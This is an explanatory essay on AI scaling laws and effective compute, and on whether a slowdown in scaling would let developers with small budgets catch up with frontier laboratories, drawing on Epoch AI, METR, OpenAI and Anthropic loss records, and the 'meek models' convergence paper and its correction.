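# What a slowdown in AI scaling would mean for access to AI, concentration of the industry and the direction of research

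## What is a slowdown in AI scaling, and is one under way?

Scaling means improving AI by using larger models, more data and more computing power. It has driven much of the field's progress since about 2020. Before then, most researchers looked for advances in new model designs. The idea that size alone could produce general intellectual ability was unfashionable and seemed simplistic, according to *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT series then got strikingly better as they got bigger, and a handful of companies began spending billions of dollars to make them bigger still.

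Those companies are the frontier developers, the few that train the most capable models. Universities, smaller firms and most governments work with far less computing power. If the growth in computing power slowed, or if extra computing power began to yield smaller gains, the gap between the two groups might narrow or become entrenched. Researchers might also turn to methods neglected in the rush to scale. These effects are still hypothetical in December 2026, because progress is speeding up by the leading laboratories' own measurements. But "slowdown" can mean several different things, some of which can happen while models keep improving.

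### What more computing power buys

Training a language model means running it over an enormous amount of text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gets a little better at predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Forethought estimates that training took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, an increase of roughly 70 times with each model.

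This first stage of training is called pretraining, and it is measured by pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The loss is the average, over every token in a test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would score 0.69, and one that gave 40 per cent would score 0.92, so a lower score is better. Pretraining loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

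A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from the resources that go into training. With compute as the only input, it looks like this:

L(C) = A·C^(−a) + L0

Here C is training compute, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. L0 is the loss from the part of text that no model could predict, however large. The loss above L0 is the reducible loss, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that its usual form is a power law of this kind.

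The exponent a is small, about 0.05 for compute in the 2020 OpenAI paper that made scaling laws famous. Suppose the floor and the reducible loss are both 1.0, for a total loss of 2.0. Ten times more compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the total falls to 1.89. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 1.79 and then 1.71. A thousand times the compute cuts the total loss by about 15 per cent. Halving the reducible part would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million.

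So returns to scale fell from the beginning, even when everything was going to plan. Forethought concludes that the scaling laws describe scaling that is poor but predictable. The laws impressed early readers because a large company could afford to multiply its compute thousands of times.

Loss also doesn't directly measure what users care about. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a study of thousands of publicly released models, estimates the best score developers could reliably reach on each task with a given amount of compute. The scores follow an S-shaped curve, which for most tasks has been stable over time, with mathematical reasoning the notable exception. Because the curve flattens at the top, progress on any test with a maximum score will eventually appear to stop whatever is happening to the models, so flat test scores alone are weak evidence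 of a slowdown.

### Effective compute and its parts

Raw FLOP counts mislead when the models come from different years, because developers have learned to get more out of each operation. Effective compute corrects for this. It is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. Three things make it grow, and they multiply together:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

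Forethought takes its growth rates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends: training compute rose about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Effective compute, which combines the two, therefore grew about twelvefold a year. The fourfold growth in training compute comes from both higher spending and better hardware. If chips delivered, say, 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, spending would have to rise almost threefold a year to produce it.

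At these rates, and with a scaling-law exponent of 0.05, twelvefold growth cuts the reducible loss by about 12 per cent a year. If training compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the reducible loss would fall by about 5 per cent a year, so progress would continue at less than half its current pace.

That assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same rate, which is doubtful. Laboratories find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. Epoch AI expects scarcer compute to lead to fewer or smaller experiments, and so to fewer discoveries. A slowdown in the biggest companies' spending could therefore also slow shared progress, meaning the improvements in hardware and algorithms that every developer can use.

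"Algorithms" is a slightly misleading label, since much of the gain has come from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a publicly known model recipe and a public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year, well short of Epoch AI's figure of threefold. However, the largest runs in the experiment used only about one two-millionth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality data. They also think model research helped mainly by making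 huge training runs possible, which a small-scale test of efficiency cannot measure.

Some companies keep these gains to themselves. Magic, a developer without a frontier-sized stock of chips, announced in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP. Magic put the cost of the run at about half a million dollars. Better algorithms can clearly still reduce the compute that training requires.

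### Three kinds of slowdown

The first kind of slowdown is falling returns, where each tenfold increase in compute produces a smaller improvement than the last. The power law already implies a mild version of this. People who worry about falling returns usually mean a sharper decline, either because models are nearing the floor on loss or because the fitted curve stops holding beyond some size.

In a compute slowdown, ten times more compute would still improve a model as much as the scaling formula predicts, but developers take longer to get that compute because they lack enough chips, power, data centres or money.

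A deliberate limit is a slowdown that companies choose or governments impose. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories agree not to push loss below common limits until they can better understand and monitor their models.

Which of these happens matters because some can help the leading companies and others their rivals. If returns to scaling fall, a company that outspends its rivals ten to one gets a smaller lead for its money, which helps the rivals. A shortage of chips or power could instead help the leaders, because companies that already have chips and supply contracts keep them, while newcomers can't buy what they need even if they have the money. If investors lose patience first, frontier spending levels off and the gap in compute at least stops widening. A deliberate limit on scaling holds the leaders in place while others catch up, though complying with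 the rules that enforce it may itself be expensive.

A fixed-budget developer, whose spending on training stays constant while frontier spending grows, improves only through shared progress in hardware and algorithms. If that progress slows, the fixed-budget developer has no other way to improve, while a frontier developer can still buy more chips. Whether a slowdown would spread access to AI therefore depends on which has slowed, spending, hardware or algorithms.

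### Data, power and time

The physical limits on scaling are easy to identify, but it is hard to predict when they will take effect. One limit is the supply of data. Developers have already collected most of the public internet, and Patel and Han point out that nobody is producing a comparable new source. Laboratories widely use synthetic data, meaning text that models generate, but Patel and Han leave open whether it can extend a body of training text without hurting the result, which they did not test.

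Electricity is another constraint on scaling. The Colossus data centre, which Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its Grok 3 model, held more than 100,000 chips and drew about 300 megawatts. A site ten times larger needs more than a gigawatt, so it may need its own power plant. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Local consent is also getting harder to win. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

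Epoch AI makes the most developed argument for a coming compute slowdown. Nobody will put a trillion dollars into AI at once, it argues, because nobody knows what it would return. Investors will pay for one step, wait for the resulting model to reach customers, and look at the revenue before deciding on the next. Bigger steps take longer, which limits how fast compute can grow.

| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
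|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Together, Epoch AI's estimates imply that lead time grows by about one year for every tenfold increase in compute. Epoch put OpenAI's compute at more than $15 billion, growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay it to about 2035.

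The slowdown could be smaller than this argument suggests. Epoch AI says the added delay could be as little as four months for each tenfold increase. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes one to two years, and a government could presumably build as quickly if it were in a hurry. Investors might also find ways to judge a model's worth without waiting for its sales. The argument also applies to a company's whole stock of chips, not to any one training run. Epoch AI thought laboratories could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. Overall, it still expected lead times to slow scaling.

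### The "wall" of 2024

People have announced a slowdown before. In late 2024 there were widespread reports that progress from pretraining had stalled. By January 2025, Caputo (2025) took the idea seriously enough to warn, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that laws on frontier AI rested on an assumption that might no longer hold. Caputo wrote that companies were turning from larger pretraining runs to "reasoning", in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers.

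Progress then sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results on many tests into one number. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Epoch AI also looked for an acceleration on four separate metrics and found it on three. The exception was a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

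In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running notes that now extends to late 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. On this reading, each company got one boost when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces what worked.

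Figures that OpenAI has since published help explain the talk of a wall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the company's pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. To anyone watching only OpenAI's pretraining, this would have looked very like a plateau. But GPT-4.5, the one much larger model of the period, did reach a lower loss, about 0.876 against about 0.904 for GPT-4o, according to the Japanese news site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A bigger model still predicted text better, so the stall in OpenAI's pretraining progress is not evidence that the scaling law had failed.

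### The record in December 2026

Those figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gave the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In it, Cotra and Denain (2026) and their colleague Tom Cunningham calculated that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, or about seven times faster. The Swedish news site Techkoll reported that the multiple ranges from four to ten depending on how one fits the lines (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

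The scaling law predicts the opposite for steady growth. If effective compute rises by the same factor every year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall gets smaller in absolute terms.

The formula also gives a rough idea of what a sevenfold change would require. With the exponent fixed, a fall seven times as steep requires raising the yearly growth factor of effective compute to the seventh power. If effective compute had been growing at the industry's rate of twelvefold a year, it would now have to grow about 36 million-fold a year, which is absurd. If it had been growing 1.5-fold a year, it would have to grow 17-fold, which is fast but believable. So either OpenAI's effective pretraining compute was growing very slowly before 2026, or something peculiar to the measurement has affected the sevenfold figure.

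Both are possible. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the second. Mowshowitz doubts it, but concedes that the held-out text is a small sample and that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Since the test text is code, a larger share of code in the training data could also lower the loss without making a model better at everything else.

gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, makes the case for the first explanation in *gw's Shortform*. By many accounts, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The line bends at almost exactly that date. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then drew on computing power it had been accumulating. gw thinks other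 explanations have to improve on this one, but does not insist that it is true. This explanation would make the jump much less dramatic. If the fall since February 2024 is spread evenly over the period to November 2026, it comes to about 0.06 a year, less than three times the old rate.

Anthropic's figures offer a partial check, because nobody has reported a similar backlog there. On 4 December its chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last with a sharply lower loss, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two companies use different test texts, so only the slopes can be compared. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's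 loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This is roughly what one would expect if a good part of OpenAI's jump was catching up, but a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain any acceleration at Anthropic.

Progress has not slowed on either loss or capability, but the two do not always move together. Kaplan stresses that loss misses a lot because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) singles out GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Capability was therefore rising while OpenAI's loss stood still. Nor did capability visibly jump when the loss dropped. METR found no bend in early 2026 on either of two broad capability indices, Techkoll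 reports, and three of its researchers have hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem.

By contrast, a panel of experts convened by Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which assesses the field every five years, sees limits to scaling. In its report of 10 November 2026, the panel credits scaling with the main advances since 2021. But Constantin reports that the panel thinks good new data is getting scarce and the computing power for a frontier model has become too expensive. The 12 members, led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, think progress will now come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer. They also warn that their report "will be out of date by the time you read it", and OpenAI published its loss record 12 days later.

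The panel's complaint and the loss records conflict less than they seem to, because the complaint is about inputs and the records are about results. Both companies plot loss against date rather than compute, so neither curve shows whether a tenfold increase in compute helps as much as it used to. Raschka would still like to see loss plotted against compute. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. That is at most five times GPT-4's figure. If training runs had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4 came out in 2023, they would have passed 10^27 FLOP by now. So at one leading company, the compute in a typical training run has grown much more slowly than the old trend, and the models have kept improving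 because of other factors.

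## Would developers with small budgets catch up?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that, even without a slowdown, shared progress alone will eventually bring a developer with a fixed budget almost level with the frontier. In the paper's model, the frontier developer multiplies its spending every year, but its lead in pretraining loss still shrinks because each additional dollar reduces the loss so little.

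A slowdown would change how quickly developers with small budgets catch up with those with large ones, and one kind of slowdown would make it take much longer. But loss is only one way to measure the gap, and by some other measures it never closes.

### How the gap opens and then closes

The three MIT researchers start from a scaling law whose constants come from work on Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind described in 2022:

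L(C) = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is effective compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the floor. Gundlach and colleagues give the exponent in OpenAI's 2020 paper as 0.057. The exponent here is about three times as large, so a tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 30 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent with the older one.

Two developers each start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. One of them, the frontier developer, also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Gundlach and colleagues get that number by dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022 by the 1.4-fold annual gain from cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, also lists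 fivefold as the current annual growth for frontier language models.

After t years, the two developers' effective compute is:

fixed budget: C0 × (1.4 × 2.8)^t = C0 × 3.92^t

frontier: C0 × (1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57)^t = C0 × 14.0^t

To get the gap in loss, put each expression into the scaling law and subtract. The 1.7 cancels, which leaves a difference of two decaying terms:

gap(t) = A·C0^(−a) × [3.92^(−at) − 14.0^(−at)]

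With A = 1070, a = 0.155 and C0 = 10^20, the factor in front is 0.85, the reducible loss that both developers start with. The rest simplifies too:

gap(t) = 0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t)

The fixed-budget developer's reducible loss falls by 19 per cent a year and the frontier developer's by 34 per cent. The gap between them starts at zero and widens as the frontier developer pulls ahead. It narrows once the frontier developer has removed most of its reducible loss, because a 34 per cent cut to the little that remains is then smaller than a 19 per cent cut to what the fixed-budget developer has left.

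The gap is widest at the moment when both losses are falling by the same absolute amount. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time at which this happens. With g_h for hardware growth, g_alg for algorithms and g_i for spending, it is:

t* = [1 / (a·ln g_i)] × ln[ ln(g_h·g_alg·g_i) / ln(g_h·g_alg) ]

The first factor comes to 5.07 and the second to 0.66, so the gap peaks after about 3.3 years. The paper calls this the "inflection" time, though it is a maximum. Murray's article from MIT's business school, *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, puts the peak at roughly five years, which doesn't match the formula.

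| Year | Frontier spending | Fixed-budget loss | Frontier loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

By year ten the frontier developer is spending 336,000 times as much as its rival for a lead of 0.09. The last row only shows where the assumption of steady exponential spending leads, since $113 trillion is roughly what the world economy produces in a year.

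The starting budget affects how large the gap is at its peak, but not how many years after year zero the peak comes. A developer that starts with a hundred times as much money faces a peak gap about half as large. Year zero is the year in which the developer's budget was enough to train a state-of-the-art model, which for $1,000 was 2017, according to the paper. GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, so the frontier's lead over a developer whose budget stayed at that level should have peaked in the early to middle 2020s.

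Gundlach and colleagues offer one way to judge whether a gap of 0.09 is large. They consider an ideal observer who knows what probability each model gives to every token, and who reads ordinary text until 95 per cent sure which model predicts better. The expected number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap, which gives 13 tokens at the peak and 30 after ten years. A real reader would need far more, but 30 tokens is only a sentence or two, so the models are still quite easy to tell apart in principle even when the graph of the gap looks nearly flat.

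### What a slowdown would do to the gap

AI progress is speeding up as of December 2026, so what follows is hypothetical. The figures come from putting the paper's values into the formula above and do not appear in the paper itself.

If the frontier developer's spending stops growing, both developers' effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year. Both terms in the formula, and therefore the gap between them, then shrink by 19 per cent a year, so the gap halves about every 3.3 years. If algorithms also stop improving, effective compute grows only because hardware gets cheaper. The gap then shrinks by 5 per cent a year and takes more than 13 years to halve.

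A second measure of the gap is how long a developer with a hundredth of the frontier's budget needs to reach the frontier's present level. Its effective compute has to grow 100-fold, which takes about 3.4 years (ln(100)/ln(3.92)) while algorithms are improving and about 13.7 years (ln(100)/ln(1.4)) when they are not.

| What has stopped growing | Effective compute of both developers | Gap in loss | Time to reach the frontier's present level with 1% of its budget |
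|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier spending | grows 3.92-fold a year | shrinks 19% a year | 3.4 years |
| Frontier spending and algorithms | grows 1.4-fold a year | shrinks 5% a year | 13.7 years |
| Frontier spending, algorithms and hardware | constant | constant | never |

The smaller developer doesn't overtake the frontier developer in these scenarios. By the time it reaches the frontier's present level, the frontier developer has also had another 3.4 or 13.7 years of shared progress. The freeze does keep the delay from growing. In the original model, where frontier spending keeps rising, the fixed-budget developer needs 1.93 years to make the progress that the frontier developer makes in one, so the delay grows even as the gap in loss narrows.

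The worst slowdown for small developers is one in which algorithms stop improving but frontier spending keeps growing. If algorithms had stopped improving at year zero while frontier spending still rose 3.57-fold a year, the gap would have peaked after about eight years instead of three, at 0.44 instead of 0.20. A freeze in spending might eventually slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers would lack compute for experiments, and lengthen the 3.4 years to nearer 13.7.

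In an appendix, Gundlach and colleagues test a slowdown in which the growth of frontier investment slows or stops after five years because of limits on energy or data. To their surprise, the gap hardly changes, because the frontier developer is already far into diminishing returns. At year five it has 0.11 of reducible loss left, which is the most that further spending could remove. Another five years of growth would multiply its budget by 580 but lower its loss at year ten by only 0.024.

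The gap at year ten is therefore 0.064 with the stall and 0.088 without it. The stall makes the gap more than a quarter smaller, although the two curves lie close together on a graph. It therefore helps small developers more than the paper's wording suggests. The test covers only a stall in investment. Hardware and algorithms keep improving, and a developer with a fixed budget depends on those improvements.

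### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

Jayson Lynch, one of the paper's authors, told Murray, "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long." A year after the paper, Lynch and his two coauthors joined colleagues in a correction that makes his prediction much less certain. The correction, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that whether small developers catch up depends on how performance is measured.

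Gundlach and colleagues use a fitted S-shaped curve to convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap in scores starts small, widens and then closes, much as the gap in loss does. But the frontier developer keeps its advantage for longer if a task requires five correct answers in a row, so whether a smaller developer has caught up may depend on whether a user needs long chains of correct steps or single answers.

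Fogelson and colleagues generalise this. Let P(C) be performance at effective compute C, where P is smooth and never falls as C rises. Both developers start with effective compute C0. Each year, the fixed-budget developer's compute grows by a factor of a and the frontier developer's by a factor of b, where b > a > 1. The developers converge on measure P if the difference in their performance after t years, P(b^t·C0) − P(a^t·C0), goes to zero as t increases.

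If P is a bounded measure, the two developers' scores always converge. Both scores climb towards the same ceiling, so the difference between them shrinks to zero, however much faster the frontier developer approaches the ceiling. This theorem also covers pretraining loss, because loss has a floor and the same argument applies.

If P is an unbounded measure, the developers converge only if P grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof also assumes that P doesn't speed up and slow down for ever when plotted against log log C.) One can see where the boundary comes from by trying some functions:

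| If performance follows | The gap after t years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| C^k, a power of compute | C0^k × (b^(kt) − a^(kt)) | widens exponentially |
| log C | t × log(b/a) | widens by the same amount every year |
| log log C | approaches log(log b / log a) | stays constant |
| anything slower, such as the square root of log log C | approaches zero | closes |

The function log log C grows extremely slowly, rising by a fixed amount each time the number of digits in C doubles. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, about the scale of GPT-4, C would have to reach 10^50 for the first such rise and 10^100 for the second. If small developers caught up on a measure with no ceiling, hardly anyone would be improving on it. In practice, then, whether they catch up depends on whether the measure has a ceiling.

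Fogelson and colleagues prove that the same measures converge if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though convergence takes longer. They add that even slower growth could change this result, especially for unbounded measures.

#### Error rates

Most capabilities can be measured both ways. Suppose an answer is T tokens long and every token has to be right. If L is the reducible loss, the chance of getting one token right is about e^(−L), and the chance of getting them all right is about e^(−LT). When errors are rare, the error rate is therefore roughly L × T, so halving it means halving L. That takes 2^(1/a) times the compute, or around 90 times with the Chinchilla exponent.

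Developers' accuracy scores converge because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. But engineers often count reliability in nines, where 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. The number of nines has no upper limit and rises in line with log C, so the gap between developers widens indefinitely on that measure.

The first paper's numbers show the same thing. At year ten, the fixed-budget developer has 0.102 of reducible loss left and the frontier developer has 0.014. The difference of 0.09 is shrinking, but the ratio of 7.2 is growing by 22 per cent every year. If errors are proportional to reducible loss, the fixed-budget model makes about seven times as many errors as the frontier model, even though their loss curves have nearly met.

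#### Chess

A chess player's Elo rating is a logarithmic version of their Bradley–Terry strength, which works like a number of lottery tickets. If one player holds 100 tickets and another holds 1, the first wins with probability 100/101. Researchers have found that in several board games, an AI player's strength grows as a power of its training compute.

If each player's chance of winning is its share of the tickets, and a human has 1 ticket, a cheap engine 100 and an expensive engine 1,000, the cheap engine beats the human 99 per cent of the time and the expensive one 99.9 per cent. The two engines seem much the same to the human, but the expensive one beats the cheap one in 91 per cent of games. Any cheap smartphone can now defeat a world chess champion, so small developers caught up long ago for anyone who only wants to beat humans, but not for anyone who has to beat the best engine. Real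 chess allows draws, which may limit how far strength can grow, so the arithmetic fits games without draws better.

#### The length of tasks

METR measures an AI model by its "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is the time the task takes a human. If a task consists of independent steps and the model fails each with probability ε, the longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. That is 69 steps at a failure rate of 1 per cent per step and 693 at 0.1 per cent. Raising success per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent is a tiny gain on a bounded measure, but it lets the model complete tasks with ten times as many steps at the same success rate.

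Fogelson and colleagues work this through with METR's data. They put the two developers level at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and let the frontier's task length double every seven months, METR's original estimate. The fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 0.55 times the speed, the ratio that their growth rates for hardware, algorithms and spending imply. The constants they publish give these figures:

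| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier task length | Fixed-budget task length | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,300 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

All four columns of results come from one trend, even though the gap on one-hour tasks shrinks from 27 percentage points to under 3 while the lead in task length grows from 34 hours to more than 14,000. Fogelson and colleagues call their results stylised estimates, not forecasts, and the trend they use is already out of date. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on a later update, METR now finds that task length has doubled about every three and a half months in recent models. At that rate, the frontier's lead after five years would be roughly two hundredfold instead of fourteenfold.

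#### Which measure matters

Whether developers with small budgets would catch up depends on what the user wants. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the agent's work every few hours and wants each stretch to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, and cheap models will get close to that. The other wants to hand over the longest job possible, and a model trained with more compute will always be better for that.

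Kinds of misuse also differ in whether they depend on a fixed threshold. Some harm becomes possible once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, and a developer with a fixed budget will eventually reach any fixed threshold. Other harm depends on how many targets an attacker can hit, which has no fixed limit.

A freeze in frontier spending would help small developers less on measures without a ceiling than on loss. After the freeze, the frontier developer would have a constant multiple of its rival's effective compute, say 100 times. On a measure that grows with the logarithm of effective compute, the gap would stop widening but never close. Task length, in the calculation above, grows roughly as the square root of effective compute, so the smaller developer would handle tasks about a tenth as long as the frontier developer's. That ratio would hold steady,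 but the difference in hours would keep growing as both improved. If hardware and algorithms also stopped improving, every gap would stay the same, whether or not the measure has a ceiling.

### How well the assumptions hold

The floor of 1.7 looks like the least certain number in the model, since it is a fitted constant and nobody has trained an AI system that comes near it. It cancels out of the gap, so it matters only indirectly. Researchers fit the floor and the exponent together, and a different floor goes with a different exponent. With the exponent of 0.057 from 2020, Gundlach and colleagues find that the peak comes after about ten years. With that exponent, the gap after a spending freeze would shrink by 7.5 per cent a year instead of 19. The catch-up times of 3.4 and 13.7 years wouldn't change, because they depend only on how fast effective compute grows.

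But these figures depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The 2.8-fold yearly gain is a conventional estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, collects three estimates, all between about three- and fourfold a year. Patel and Han's experiments with public data and model recipes gave a little under twofold, which would stretch the 3.4 years to nearly five. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to match a capability some model already has falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a developer with a hundredth of the budget would reach the frontier's present level in 12 to 18 months.

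MIRI's measure is arguably the right one, since a follower has to match an existing model. But some of the fall it measures may come from followers training on the outputs of stronger models rather than from better algorithms, and that depends on the leaders continuing to publish. These estimates support little more precision than a range of one to five years.

Fogelson and colleagues also assume that everyone benefits equally from progress in hardware and algorithms. They acknowledge that some advances stay secret and that others help more at larger scale, but argue that the long-run result holds as long as shared progress doesn't stop altogether. This is mathematically correct, but the result can take a very long time to appear. If hardware were the only shared source of progress, small developers would fall further behind for the first eight years.

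Recent events don't fit the assumption of smooth progress either. In the model, the yearly fall in the frontier's loss gets smaller by a third each year, but OpenAI's loss has been falling much faster since February 2026 than before, by about 0.156 a year, according to calculations by Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham. A fixed-budget developer that removes 19 per cent of its reducible loss each year would need a reducible loss of about 0.8 to match that rate. GPT-4.5's total loss on the same test, including any irreducible part, was only about 0.88. So the gap between OpenAI and any developer on a fixed budget was very probably widening in 2026, even if part of OpenAI's jump came from a backlog of delayed improvements. The model allows for temporary widening, and the other developers will narrow the gap somewhat if OpenAI's methods spread.

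#### Beyond the prediction of text

The most serious doubt about the convergence argument concerns its assumption that every developer trains its models to predict the same fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the gap closes because predicting human text requires a limited number of abilities, and models master rarer and narrower ones as they grow. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data break the assumption, since a model that learns from its own attempts at a task can acquire skills that no human text contains. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their model of the closing gap applies in such cases.

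A large part of progress now doesn't show up in pretraining loss, so the formula for the gap leaves it out. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It fits their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to the loss of the underlying base model and the release date. At constant loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of the improvement came without any better prediction of text. With only 19 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from 35 to 75 per cent.

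It isn't obvious which side this helps. All of Ivanov's models are open-weight, so developers outside the leading closed laboratories clearly know how to get these gains, but reinforcement learning needs a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that early that year, laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic expected to reach the limits of their computing infrastructure within one or two years if they kept expanding reinforcement learning at the same rate. Once frontier developers spend heavily on this stage too, a developer with a fixed budget has the same disadvantage in reinforcement learning as in earlier training. How much that matters again depends on the measure, because a score on a set of exam questions has a maximum however the model was trained, while the length of a research project that a model can complete does not.

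Small developers might instead make up for weaker training by letting their models work on each problem for longer. Gundlach and colleagues adopt an earlier proposal in which training and inference compute substitute for each other, so that doubling one and halving the other leaves performance unchanged. Extra inference then has the same diminishing returns as extra training, and their conclusion still holds. Fogelson and colleagues agree for test scores, which are bounded. They leave open what happens when the frontier developer increases both kinds of compute at once, which is the realistic case.

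Even within ordinary text, a small difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of elementary arithmetic. Sums make up a tiny share of all text, so a model that has learned addition has only a slightly lower average loss than one that hasn't. If the most economically important abilities are rare in the training text, two models could have almost the same loss but perform very differently in practice.

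#### What the data on model size show

The first paper's evidence on training is weak, as its authors admit. They found signs that the best models within a fixed range of running costs were rapidly converging with the best models overall, but this concerns the price of using AI. To test their claim about training, they needed to know how much compute went into each model, which companies rarely disclose. They used parameter counts instead, which are a poor substitute because developers publish them only for open-weight models and often train small models for unusually long or on the outputs of larger ones.

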